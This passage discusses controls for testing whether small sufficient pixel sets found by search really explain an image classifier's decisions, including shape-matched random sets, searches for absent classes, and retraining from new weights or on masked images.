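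Random sets are a weak comparison because a search picks the best of many candidates and will nearly always beat them. They should at least be similar in shape to the found set, because scattered pixels disturb a network more than a compact region does. A stricter control is to run the same search for a class that is not in the picture. If a photograph of a duck yields an equally small set that makes the network equally confident in "crossword puzzle", then finding a small sufficient set for "duck" is not evidence that the network relied on that set.

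Retraining the network on ordinary images from different starting weights tests whether the set reflects a signal that training finds repeatedly. Retraining it on images with randomly masked patches tests whether the set still works when the network has been trained on masked images. If the set fails either test, the claim that the network uses it applies only to the original network and has to be supported by tests on that network. A failure doesn't prove that the original network didn't use the set, because the retrained networks may have learned different functions.
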